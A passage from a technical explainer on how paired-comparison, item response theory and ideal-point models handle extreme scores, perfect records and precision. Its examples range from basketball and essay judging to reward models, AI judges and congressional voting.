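Linacre (1998), in *Paired Comparison*, tested several repairs against later results. By 30 November 1998, 87 American college basketball teams had played 124 games among themselves. For 52 of the teams the results were enough to estimate scores directly. The other 35 had only won or only lost. By 22 December the same teams had played 203 games and all of them had both won and lost, so the December scores needed no repair. Linacre compared them with the November scores under each method:

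| Repair in November | Correlation with December scores | Spread compared with December |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust perfect and winless records by 0.3 | 0.59 | Much wider |
| Adjust them by 0.5 | 0.56 | Slightly narrower than with 0.3, but still too wide |
| Add a win and a loss against an average team, at half weight | 0.67 | Too narrow, with teams crowded in the middle |
| Add a loss to a team 5 points above average and a win over one 5 points below | 0.71 | Slightly wider |

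The spread matters because doubling every score changes the predicted win probabilities a lot but leaves a correlation unchanged. With the average imaginary team, the November scores were so close together that they predicted winners little better than a coin toss. Linacre also objects to the adjusted win count on principle, because it always places an unbeaten team about one point above a team with a similar schedule and one loss, even after many games, when one would expect the two to be nearly equal.

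Linacre concludes that the very strong and very weak imaginary teams worked best with these data. But the data cover only part of one season, and the lead of 0.71 over 0.67 is small for 87 teams. The December scores are also a weak standard, since they rest on fewer than five games per team and include the November games. Linacre took the distance of 5 points from pilot work on college football. It happened to suit the December basketball scores but might not suit another set of items.

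### Adaptive schedules

Close contests are the most informative, so some assessors schedule each new comparison between items that look about equal so far. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, found that this can badly distort the repaired scores. They studied comparative judgement, in which examiners mark essays by comparing them in pairs. The most common penalty in that field, with a default strength of 0.3, changes an item's win count by

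$$0.3\left(1 - 2 \times \text{share of comparisons won}\right)$$

The penalty deducts 0.3 of a win from an unbeaten essay. But under an adaptive schedule, an excellent essay mostly meets other excellent essays and may win only 60% of the time, which reduces the penalty to 0.06. The winner of a close contest between two strong essays tends to get too high a score, and the penalty hardly corrects it. The α-adjustment is an alternative that replaces the share of contests won with the essay's predicted chance of beating each other essay, averaged over all of them. If that average is 95%, the essay loses 0.27 of a win, however strong its actual opponents were.

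Hamilton and Tawn simulated 1,000 assessments of 100 items, with 20 comparisons per item, for each of three distributions of true scores. All four penalties they tried worked well when items were paired at random. When each round paired items with similar records, every method made high scores too high and low scores too low, but the α-adjustment had by far the smallest bias.

They then reanalysed judgments of 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. One group of examiners had followed an adaptive schedule, with 14.4 judgments per essay, and another had judged random pairs, with 13.3 per essay. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated scores:

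| Penalty | Adaptive schedule | Random schedule | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | Not finite | 1.52 |
| Firth's method | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Usual penalty, 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Average imaginary item, 0.25 | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment, 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

With all the data, about 31 judgments per essay, the five penalties give nearly the same results. With the adaptive data alone, the choice of penalty changes the spread almost threefold, and Firth's method does worst, even though it has the strongest theoretical support for random schedules. An extreme score therefore depends partly on the penalty, and a reader can't interpret it without knowing which penalty the analyst used and how strong it was. Hamilton and Tawn complain that studies in their field often leave this unclear.

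For adaptive schedules, they recommend correcting the scores by simulation where possible. The analyst simulates new assessments from the fitted scores, using the same scheduling rule, measures how far the new estimates overshoot on average, and subtracts that amount. This removed nearly all the bias in their simulations, but it requires the full details of the scheduling rule, which they didn't have for the essays.

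### The bias from a cap

A cap causes the opposite error. In *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) simulated 25 items with true scores evenly spaced from −1 to 1, compared each pair 5 times, and capped the estimates at the same limits. On average, the estimates were too low for the best items and too high for the worst. An item with a true score of 1 will sometimes get a lower estimate by chance, but the cap prevents the higher estimates that would balance the low ones.

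Removing the cap doesn't work, because an item can win every comparison and get an infinite score, which makes the average squared error infinite. Wang and colleagues instead set the cap somewhat beyond the true range, at 2 in this example. They prove that with $d$ items and $k$ comparisons per pair, the worst bias shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{dk}$ when the cap is exactly at the true range. With the wider cap, it shrinks about as fast as $1/(dk)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the squared error shrinks at the same rate under both caps. The true range is unknown in practice, so they advise using a generous estimate. Their proofs assume that every pair is compared equally often, although simulations with sparser comparisons gave similar results.

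### Perfect records in a reward model

Each response in HH-RLHF appears in about one comparison, so nearly every response has either always won or always lost. If each response had its own separate score, the best fit would put an infinite gap between the two scores in each pair. A reward model can avoid this because winning responses share features with responses that lost. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that classical Bradley-Terry theory doesn't apply directly when a single network produces all the scores.

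For reward models, the corresponding condition concerns the features. Reward-model training is logistic regression on score differences, for which Albert and Anderson gave the condition in 1984. There is no finite best fit if moving the weights in some direction raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's in at least one pair and never lowers it in any pair. For example, if annotators rejected the insulting reply in every pair where only one reply was insulting, increasing the penalty on insults always lowers the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a reward model may learn only coarse distinctions if all the rejected responses are obviously bad. Annotators are also least likely to make contrary choices in such pairs.

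In practice training stops somewhere. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, each pair's push on the weights is proportional to $1-\sigma(g)$, which vanishes as the model becomes confident. Suppose a single weight sets the gap, starts at zero, and meets no contrary choices. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the gap follows

$$g + e^{g} = 1 + t$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. The gap is 4.57 at $t = 100$, 6.90 at 1,000 and 9.21 at 10,000, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3. Real training methods rescale their steps, which changes the rate. The single pass through the data that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as common practice is thus also a choice about how large such gaps become.

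Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, has the same effect as a prior. If the developer adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}g^2$ to the average loss, the gap $g$ settles where $1-\sigma(g) = \lambda g$. The gap is then 3.36 for $\lambda = 0.01$, 5.25 for 0.001 and 7.23 for 0.0001. If only 1% of the pairs involve the feature, the gap for $\lambda = 0.0001$ drops from 7.23 to 3.36, even though annotators were just as unanimous, because fewer pairs contribute to the loss while the penalty stays the same.

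*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the drift of predicted probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models. Its method adds a penalty for moving away from a prior distribution, and the paper includes a proof that the best fit is then finite. The size of the gap between scores depends on the prior and the strength of the penalty, both of which the developer chooses.

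## How does item response theory measure precision along a scale?

Testers usually use item response theory to score an exam paper with every answer correct. This family of models puts pupils and questions on one scale and gives a separate standard error for each point on it, so testers can see where an exam will measure badly before anyone takes it. The same calculation works for preference data.

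### Pupils against questions

In the simplest version, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, a pupil has an ability $\theta$, a question has a difficulty $b$, and

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a pupil on one side and a question on the other. A correct answer counts as a win for the pupil and a wrong answer as a win for the question. Pupils are never compared directly with each other, so the comparison graph links them only through questions. The ability of a pupil who answers every question correctly has no finite maximum likelihood estimate, for the same reason that the score of an unbeaten item has none.

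The two-parameter model, which Allan Birnbaum published in 1968, gives each question a discrimination $a$ as well:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

A pupil whose ability is one point above a question's difficulty answers correctly 62% of the time if $a = 0.5$, 73% if $a = 1$ and 88% if $a = 2$. Political scientists fit a closely related model to legislators' votes.

Exam software can fit paired comparisons because the formulas match. Linacre (1997), in *Paired Comparisons with Standard Rasch Software*, gives each player a row and each match a column, with a 1 for the winner and a 0 for the loser. The program treats the match as a question that both players answered and puts its difficulty halfway between them. If A beats B in 75% of their matches, the program places A 1.10 above the match and B 1.10 below it. The gap is then 2.20, twice the correct value, so the analyst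 halves the scores. The reported standard errors are 1.4 times the correct size, so halving them too leaves them at 71% of the correct size.

Linacre's example is a 1971 chess tournament in Venice, excluding drawn games. The standard errors in his table appear to be half what they should be. After correction, Browne, who came top with 7 wins in 8 decided games, has a standard error of about 1.2. Mariotti, who won 6 of 8, has one of about 1.0. Damjanovic, in the middle of the table with only 4 decided games, has the largest, about 1.5.

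### Information at each point on the scale

One answer to a two-parameter question carries information $a^2P(1-P)$ about the pupil's ability. Plotted against ability, this *item information function* is a hump with its peak at the question's difficulty. If the answers are independent once ability is fixed, the humps add up to the *test information function*:

$$I(\theta) = \sum_i a_i^2\,P_i(\theta)\big(1-P_i(\theta)\big), \qquad \text{SE}(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{I(\theta)}}$$

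Take an exam of twenty Rasch questions, four at each difficulty from −2 to 2. For a pupil of ability 0 the information is

$$4\,(0.105 + 0.197 + 0.250 + 0.197 + 0.105) = 3.41$$

and the standard error is 0.54. A pupil of ability 4 is 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 points above the five groups of questions, so the sum is

$$4\,(0.002 + 0.007 + 0.018 + 0.045 + 0.105) = 0.71$$

and the standard error is 1.19.

| Ability | Information | Standard error | Expected correct answers | Chance of a perfect paper |
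|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.41 | 0.54 | 10.0 | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 3.17 | 0.56 | 13.3 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.46 | 0.64 | 16.2 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1.48 | 0.82 | 18.2 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.19 | 19.2 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.85 | 19.7 | 74% |

The error grows slowly within the range of the questions' difficulties and quickly beyond it. Four extra questions at difficulty 4 would lower the error at ability 4 from 1.19 to 0.77, while four extra questions at difficulty 0 would lower it only to 1.13.

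Sharper questions improve precision in the middle of the scale but reduce it at the edges. If all twenty questions had a discrimination of 2, the standard error would fall from 0.54 to 0.36 at ability 0 but rise from 1.19 to 1.75 at ability 4. A sharp question separates pupils just above its difficulty from those just below, but pupils far above it almost all answer correctly and those far below almost all answer incorrectly.

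### Ceilings, floors and a single reliability figure

A *ceiling effect* occurs when many of the people or items being tested get the highest score the test can record. Pupils of ability 4 and 5, for example, will often hand in identical perfect papers, which makes it impossible to tell them apart from their answers. A *floor effect* occurs when many get the lowest score.

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 rerankers, models that sort search results by relevance. The standard measure scores a reranker from 0 to 1, using human labels of which documents are relevant. On 45.6% of the queries in one benchmark collection, all 14 rerankers scored 1, all scored 0, or at least half of the pairs of rerankers tied.

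Testers often summarise precision in one number, the marginal reliability:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the scores}}{\text{variance of the scores} + \text{average error variance}}$$

Suppose the pupils' abilities follow a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and we use the true abilities for the variance of the scores. The average error variance on the twenty-question exam is then about 0.32, and the reliability is 0.76, above the usual threshold of 0.7. But at ability 4 the error variance is 1.41, larger than the variance in the pupils' abilities. Only about one pupil in 740 has an ability above 3, so the large errors there hardly change the average.

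Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, calculated a version of this figure for seven AI judges, which are language models that rate texts or images in place of people. They used the graded response model, which extends the two-parameter model to ratings by giving each boundary between two grades its own difficulty. Reliability ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 across the judges when they rated the relevance of summaries, but from 0.34 to 0.53 when they judged whether a chat reply was understandable, a yes-or-no question. The lower range may be partly because a yes-or-no scale has a single boundary and so measures well only near one point. Three other chat criteria had reliabilities of 0.57 to 0.87 with three grades and 0.90 to 0.95 with five. Using seven grades did not consistently improve reliability further.

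These reliability figures are averages over all the texts, so they don't show how precisely a judge scores the best and worst ones. They also come from treating four nearly identical wordings of each judge's instructions as four test items, so a judge can get a high reliability just by giving each text the same score under every wording. On image tasks, the judges' reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, but their ratings had almost no correlation with people's.

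### What estimators do to extreme scores

Many testing programs report a Bayesian estimate, which combines the answers with a prior distribution of ability. The prior pulls each estimate towards the prior's centre, an effect called *shrinkage*, which matters most where the answers carry little information. Thomas Warm's 1989 weighted likelihood estimator instead aims to remove most of the bias in the maximum likelihood estimate. For Rasch and two-parameter questions, it multiplies the likelihood by $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$. This is Firth's method applied to a single unknown ability, so the estimates are finite for the same reason as Firth's.

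On the twenty-question exam the methods give these abilities:

| Correct answers | Maximum likelihood | Warm's estimator | Normal prior, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 3.72 | 3.37 | 2.24 |
| 20 | Infinite | 4.58 | 2.57 |

Under the prior, no pupil's estimate can exceed 2.57, so a pupil of true ability 4 always gets an estimate at least 1.43 too low. The reported uncertainty is also misleading, because the usual approximation gives a perfect paper a posterior standard deviation of 0.59, about the same as the exam's standard error for an average pupil. Much of that apparent precision comes from the prior. This is reasonable if abilities of 4 are as rare as the prior implies, but the exam can't confirm that they are. Warm's estimator has a higher ceiling, at 4.58, and a single answer accounts for the 1.21 difference between its top two estimates.

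### Annotators and criteria as test items

In preference data, the discrimination parameter $\beta$, which multiplies the gap, can represent an annotator's reliability. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version in which $\beta$ is 1 for a fully committed annotator and 0 for one who labels at random. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which introduces a mental-health dataset labeled by clinicians, also gives each annotator separate parameters. Its model pools each annotator's choices across questions to avoid overfitting the few labels on each question.

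For two equally good replies, an annotator with a discrimination value of 0.5 provides a quarter as much information as one with a value of 1. At a gap of 4, the less consistent annotator provides more information, 0.026 compared with 0.018. That annotator picks the worse reply about 12% of the time, compared with 2% for the other, and the frequency of these errors depends on the size of the gap. The less consistent annotator is more informative here only if the analyst knows that annotator's discrimination value. From a single pair of replies, the analyst can estimate only the product of the discrimination value and the gap, so other comparisons are needed to separate the two.

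Discrimination can also stand for the sharpness of a criterion. Schmidt and colleagues had an AI judge check documents against five yes-or-no criteria and fitted a two-parameter model to the answers:

| Criterion | Discrimination | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic of the query | 1.17 | −2.57 |
| Contains useful information | 1.05 | −2.00 |
| Discusses the particular thing asked about | 0.94 | −0.25 |
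| Answers the question directly | 1.16 | 0.71 |
| Treats the topic in depth | 0.69 | 4.12 |

With these values, one set of five answers gives a standard error of about 4.7 at a score of −6, 1.1 at −2, 1.2 at 0, 1.6 at 2 and 2.5 at 4. The rubric measures excellent documents poorly because only the last criterion has a difficulty above 1, and it is also the least sharp. Schmidt and colleagues build a relevance measure from the model that partly accounts for this. The measure rises with the score at a rate proportional to the information, so a one-point difference in score changes it less where the criteria are imprecise.

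An analyst can draw the same curve for a set of comparisons by summing $p(1-p)$ over the opponents at each possible score. Where the curve is low, a new reply with that score would be poorly measured.

The criteria also address the free constant that comparisons leave for every prompt. The researchers first ranked the documents for each query with a Bradley–Terry tournament, then linked the tournament scores $\hat{s}$ to the shared criteria:

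$$P(\text{document passes criterion } c) = \sigma\big(a_c(\tau\hat{s} + \alpha - b_c)\big)$$

Each query has its own offset $\alpha$ and scale $\tau$, while all queries share the same criteria. The scale varied about threefold, so the same tournament gap could mean quite different things on two queries. To test the result, 46 people graded documents without seeing any scores. The adjustment raised the correlation across queries between the mean score and the mean human grade from 0.538 to 0.795.

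### Rewards from a rubric

Developers sometimes train language models with a rubric instead of a reward model. An AI judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with an estimate of the response's quality $z$. They use a two-parameter model with the normal curve as its link function:

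$$P(\text{criterion met}) = \Phi\big(a(z-b)\big)$$

A small network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the wording of the prompt and the criterion and keeps adjusting to new verdicts during training. The reward is the most probable value of $z$ given the verdicts, under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

With $u = a(z-b)$, one verdict carries information

$$I(z) = \frac{a^2\,\phi(u)^2}{\Phi(u)\,\big(1-\Phi(u)\big)}$$

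where $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve. For $a = 1$ this is 0.64 when quality equals difficulty, 0.13 two points away and 0.0006 four points away. A response far above all the criteria therefore gets its score largely from the prior. The prior also keeps the reward finite if a response passes or fails everything.

On a rubric with 29 criteria of difficulty 0 and one easy criterion of difficulty −2, all with a discrimination of 1, a response that passes everything gets 1.91, however good it is. Failing one ordinary criterion lowers the score to 1.56, and failing only the easy one lowers it to 1.36. A simple sum with equal points would treat the two failures alike, and so would the logistic curve. Under the normal curve, an unexpected failure counts for more the further the response seems to be above the criterion. This makes sense if the verdict is right, but it also means that a judge's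 mistake on an easy criterion lowers the scores of the best responses the most. In repeated judging, an average of 1.27% of verdicts differed from the majority of three. If mistakes occurred at that rate and were independent, about a third of responses would have at least one wrong verdict on a 30-criterion rubric.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on four sets of prompts, two of them medical and general science questions, and used GPT-5.5 as the judge. The trained model met about 75.1% of the criteria on average, compared with 73.4% for a model trained on summed points. The gain in the medical and science sets was 2.8 to 5.6 points on criteria that the original model had failed at least half the time. With two other language models, the average differences were −0.2 and 0.1 points. Each condition had a single training run, so the 1.7-point advantage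 might not repeat.

The researchers also used the information function to choose which criteria to judge. With half the criteria, the method stayed within 0.1 points of training on summed points with the full rubric. Choosing by information could leave 21% of the criteria unjudged on average and still reproduce the full-rubric training signal with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 13% when choosing by sharpness alone and 10% when choosing at random. It did better than both on all four sets of prompts. On two sets, choosing by sharpness alone did no better than choosing at random, which suggests that a criterion's difficulty also has to suit the responses.

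The results are split by the difficulty of the criteria, not by how many a response passed, so they give only indirect evidence about responses that pass or fail nearly everything. Training compares groups of responses to the same prompt, and between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria had the same verdict for every response in a group. The method broke some of the ties left by summing points, reducing the share of tied pairs in groups of eight from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical prompts and from 20.6% to 19.1% on science prompts. But two responses with identical verdicts always get identical rewards, so separating two that pass everything requires harder criteria.

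### One trait and independent answers

All these standard errors assume that the answers are independent once the score is fixed. If an exam contained ten questions and a reworded copy of each, and pupils always gave the same answer to a question and its copy, the usual formula would count the evidence twice. It would then give a standard error of 0.54 when the correct value is 0.77.

Schmidt and colleagues found that answers to any two of their criteria had an average correlation of 0.60, which fell to 0.123 after accounting for the document's score. In the rubric study, estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. The rest was concentrated in criteria with similar wording. Between 14% and 24% of the most similarly worded pairs showed excess dependence, compared with the 10% to 12% expected by chance. The model therefore seems a fair approximation for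 varied criteria, but it probably overstates precision when two criteria in a rubric measure nearly the same thing.

The models also assume a single trait. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the assumptions of Bradley–Terry reward models that are often violated. In the Rasch model, the ability estimate depends only on the number of correct answers. A pupil who gets the ten easiest questions right and a pupil who gets the ten hardest right both receive an ability of 0 with a standard error of 0.54, although the second pattern of answers is very improbable under the model. A reward model could similarly give an accurate but insulting reply the same middling score, and the same reported precision, as a reply that is mediocre throughout.

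Analysts look for such cases in the residuals, the differences between the observed results and the fitted model's predictions. In Linacre's chess data, Hort unexpectedly lost to Zichichi, one of the weakest players. A misfit statistic that should be near 1 was 9.90 for Hort and 8.67 for Zichichi, but neither player's standard error indicated the problem. Recent work applies these models to AI judges. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) treats AI graders as the pupils and the answers they grade as the questions. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) examines whether the responses that remain hard to judge after fitting are the same for AI judges as for people. If they differ, agreement on ordinary responses would be weak evidence that the judges can be trusted on unusual ones.

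## How do ideal-point models treat the ends of a scale?

Ideal-point models suit qualities that a reply can have too much or too little of, such as length or formality. In the models discussed so far, a higher score always meant a better item. Ideal-point models instead place people and items on the same scale and assume that each person prefers the items nearest their own position, called their *ideal point*. Political scientists have long used these models to estimate legislators' positions from their votes, and have found several ways in which the reported precision of an extreme position can mislead.

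### Liking what lies nearest

The psychologist Clyde Coombs set out the idea in 1950. Suppose three replies to a question are 100, 300 and 600 words long. Someone whose ideal length is 250 words would rank the 300-word reply first, the 100-word reply second and the 600-word reply last, because they are 50, 150 and 350 words from the ideal. Someone with an ideal of 550 words would rank them 600, 300, 100. Folding the scale at a person's ideal point gives that person's ranking, so Coombs called the reverse step, recovering the scale from the rankings, *unfolding*.

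A peak of this kind is hard to detect from comparisons that all fall on one side of it. Suppose a person's score for a reply of $z$ hundred words is $-0.3(z-5)^2$, which is highest at 500 words. Under the logistic curve, this person picks a 200-word reply over a 100-word one 89% of the time and a 300-word reply over a 200-word one 82% of the time, but a 1,000-word reply over a 900-word one only 6% of the time. An analyst who had only the first two comparisons, in equal numbers, and assumed that the score rises linearly with length would predict that the person picks the 1,000-word reply 85% of the time.

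The drop from 89% to 82% is the only sign of the peak in those data. About 190 comparisons of each kind are needed before the drop is twice its standard error. Even then, the data would be roughly compatible with both a peak at 350 words and no peak.

### From distances to votes

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, start from Coombs's assumption and arrive at a model without any peak. A legislator with ideal point $x$ chooses between a "yea" that would put policy at $y$ and a "nay" that would leave it at $n$. The legislator's liking for each outcome falls with the square of its distance, plus some random noise:

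$$U_{\text{yea}} = -(x-y)^2 + \text{noise}, \qquad U_{\text{nay}} = -(x-n)^2 + \text{noise}$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $x^2$, and apart from the noise what remains is a straight line in $x$:

$$U_{\text{yea}} - U_{\text{nay}} = 2(y-n)\,x - (y^2-n^2) = 2(y-n)\left(x - \frac{y+n}{2}\right)$$

If the difference between the two noise terms follows a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

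$$P(\text{yea}) = \Phi\big(a(x-m)\big), \qquad a = \frac{2(y-n)}{\sigma}, \quad m = \frac{y+n}{2}$$

This is the two-parameter model from educational testing, with the legislator's ideal point as ability, the midpoint $m$ between the two outcomes as difficulty, and $a$ as discrimination. Only $a$ and $m$ can be estimated from the votes. For example, a vote between outcomes at 0 and 1 with $\sigma = 1$ is indistinguishable from a vote between outcomes at −1 and 2 with $\sigma = 3$.

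The derivation also implies that the legislators furthest from both outcomes are the most likely to pick the nearer one. *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) shows how odd this can be, using the example of a legislator who wants no new F-22 fighter planes. With squared distances, the difference between 1,000 planes and 998 matters about 17 times as much to her as the difference between 60 and 58.

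NOMINATE, a family of programs that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed for the US Congress, uses a bell-shaped curve instead, $\beta e^{-w^2 d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ and $w$ are constants. The curve flattens far from the ideal point, so a distant legislator hardly cares which outcome wins. With a yea at 1, a nay at 0, $\beta = 5$, $w = 1$ and normal noise, the two assumptions give these chances of a yea:

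| Legislator's position | Squared distance | Bell-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 52% |

The choice of curve almost entirely determines how a model treats people at the ends of the scale, but it makes little difference near the two outcomes. Carroll and colleagues estimated the curve from the data by fitting a mixture, in which a parameter of 0 means squared distance and 1 means the bell shape. On simulated votes, the estimates were 0.05 for pure squared distance and 0.99 for the pure bell shape. The estimate was 0.996 for the Senate of 2005–07 and 0.998 for Supreme Court decisions from 1953 to 2008. But with only nine justices and 213 decisions, the method could not distinguish the two curves. Small datasets will therefore seldom show how people at the ends behave, and the model's treatment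 of them will depend on which curve the analyst chooses.

### Simulated votes and posterior samples

A one-dimensional NOMINATE fit to 100 legislators and 500 votes has 1,101 unknowns. Calculating all the standard errors requires inverting a matrix with that many rows, which was impractical on early computers. W-NOMINATE, a later version of the program, therefore held the bills fixed at their estimated positions and calculated each legislator's standard error separately. This is the same shortcut as treating the opponents' scores as known in paired comparisons, and it leaves out part of the uncertainty.

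Lewis and Poole (2003), in *Measuring Bias and Uncertainty in Ideal Point Estimates via the Parametric Bootstrap*, replaced the shortcut with simulation:

1. Fit the model to the real votes and calculate the probability of each vote that a legislator cast.
2. Toss a weighted coin for every vote, keeping the real vote with that probability and reversing it otherwise.
3. Fit the model again to the simulated votes, so that the bills' positions change along with the legislators'.
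4. Repeat 1,000 times and measure how far each legislator's estimates spread around the original one.

In the two Senates and one House that Lewis and Poole studied, the standard errors on the main left–right dimension were mostly between 0.03 and 0.08, on a scale from −1 to +1. For the Senate of 1967–68, the old standard errors were about half as large as the simulated ones, and they note that the understatement was worst for legislators with extreme positions. This is expected because few bills have midpoints near the extremes, and the positions of those bills are themselves uncertain.

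Charles Goodell was both a rare and an extreme case in the same Senate. He took over Robert Kennedy's seat in September 1968 and cast only 31 usable votes. In a second model with squared distances, called Quadratic-Normal, his position on the second dimension was −0.97 with a standard error of 0.30. For 92 of the 101 senators, the standard error on that dimension was 0.10 or less.

Clinton and colleagues used a Bayesian method. Their program, IDEAL, gives every unknown a prior distribution and then draws thousands of samples from the posterior, which describes how plausible each combination of values is given the votes. It alternates between drawing new ideal points while the bills' values are held fixed and drawing new values for the bills while the ideal points are held fixed. The spread of a legislator's sampled positions measures the uncertainty about that legislator's ideal point, including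 the part that comes from uncertainty about the bills.

Lewis and Poole ran all three programs on the Senate of 1997–98, in one dimension, and rescaled the results to run from −1 to +1. The estimated positions correlated at about 0.99 for each pair of programs, but IDEAL's standard errors correlated at −0.55 with W-NOMINATE's and at −0.44 with those of the Quadratic-Normal model. Senators with smaller standard errors in IDEAL therefore tended to have larger ones in the other two programs.

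### Fixed ends and discarded votes

The models differ mostly at the ends of the scale. The outermost senators had very small standard errors under W-NOMINATE and the Quadratic-Normal model, but the largest standard errors of any senators under IDEAL.

In one dimension, W-NOMINATE always places the most extreme legislator on each side at exactly −1 or +1. A senator who ranks as the most conservative in all 1,000 simulations therefore gets +1 every time and has a standard error of zero. The Quadratic-Normal model also allows no position beyond −1 or +1, but it doesn't assign anyone to those ends, and IDEAL has no hard limit on positions.

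When a model limits estimates to a maximum of 1, a senator's estimate looks more precise the further out the senator really is. Suppose that, without the limit, a senator's estimates would spread around 1.0 with a standard error of 0.10. The limit turns every estimate above 1 into exactly 1, and the apparent standard error falls to about 0.06. If the estimates would have spread around 1.2 instead, nearly all of them become 1, and the apparent standard error is under 0.01.

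IDEAL's larger errors make more sense at the ends of the scale, but they were too large overall. Its prior fixed the scale's location only loosely, so all the senators' positions drifted together from sample to sample. This drift cancels when two senators are compared, and removing it lowered the average error from 0.073 to 0.043, compared with 0.059 for W-NOMINATE and 0.033 for Quadratic-Normal.

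Ranks don't depend on the scale, and the three programs gave very similar results for them. Senators at the ends and in the centre had narrow rank intervals, while those in the middle of each party had wide ones. We can therefore be confident that a senator is among the most conservative without knowing how far they are from the rest. The intervals at the ends are also narrower because nobody can rank above first.

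Discarding lopsided votes also affects estimates at the extremes. W-NOMINATE drops any vote in which less than 2.5% of legislators were in the minority. For the House of 1999–2000, it used 871 votes, while Clinton and colleagues used all 1,073 non-unanimous votes in IDEAL. The two sets of ideal points correlated at 0.996, but the extra votes let IDEAL distinguish between the most extreme Democrats, whom W-NOMINATE bunched together.

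A lopsided vote, like a very hard exam question, helps locate people near the end of a scale. If the five most left-wing members oppose a bill and everyone else supports it, the vote's midpoint lies between those five and the rest, where information about members' positions is scarce. A developer who removed nearly unanimous pairs from preference data, thinking they teach the model little, could lose the same kind of evidence.

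An extreme legislator's position remains hard to measure even when analysts keep every vote. Clinton and colleagues looked for changes in senators' positions after James Jeffords left the Republican party in 2001. Paul Wellstone, a Democrat on the far left, had the largest estimated change, but the estimates of his positions were considerably less precise than those for Jeffords. The probability that Wellstone's change was actually the largest was 28%, compared with 7% for Jeffords.

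### When opposite ends vote the same way

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the model were right, so it doesn't show when legislators vote for reasons the model leaves out. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez entered the House in 2019 with a reputation as one of its most left-wing members, but her NOMINATE score was more conservative than those of about 90% of her party. She had often voted with Republicans against her own party's bills, which they thought went too far and she thought didn't go far enough.

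Suppose 100 votes all have a midpoint of 0 and a discrimination of 1 under the logistic curve. A loyal left-wing member who sides with the right on 5 of them has an estimated position of −2.94, with a standard error of 0.46. A more radical member who also rejects 15 compromise bills as too weak sides with the right on 20, and has an estimated position of −1.39, with a standard error of 0.25. The model therefore places the more radical member nearer the centre, and the smaller standard error makes that position look more certain than the loyal member's.

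Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, deal with this using the generalized graded unfolding model, which James Roberts and colleagues published in 2000 for surveys. If a survey asks people whether they agree that immigration enforcement in the US is about right, some will disagree because they want more enforcement and others because they want less. The model therefore starts with four hidden responses: disagreeing from below, agreeing from below, agreeing from above and disagreeing from above. It then adds the probabilities of the two ways of agreeing, and does the same for the two ways of disagreeing.

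For a yes-or-no item, the formula simplifies to

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha w}\left(e^{\alpha d} + e^{-\alpha d} - 1\right)}, \qquad d = \theta - \delta$$

where $\theta$ is the person's position, $\delta$ the item's position, $\alpha$ the discrimination and $w$ roughly the distance at which agreement falls to a half. (This $w$ is unrelated to the one in NOMINATE.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $w = 2$:

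| Distance from the item, either side | Chance of agreeing | Information about position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0 |
| 1 | 78% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 28% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.11 |

The information is zero at the peak, because a small step in either direction barely changes the chance of agreeing. If $\delta$ lies far outside the range of people's positions, everyone falls on one side of the hump, which has nearly the same shape as the ordinary logistic curve. A single model can therefore fit both kinds of item.

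A person who rejects a moderate statement may be at either end of the scale, so the likelihood can have two peaks. If someone's answers fit positions of −3 and +3 equally well, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 3, although 0 may be the one position inconsistent with the answers. A single estimate with a standard error is a poor summary here. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery sample the posterior with several linked chains, some of which move freely between peaks, and decide afterwards which end to label as left.

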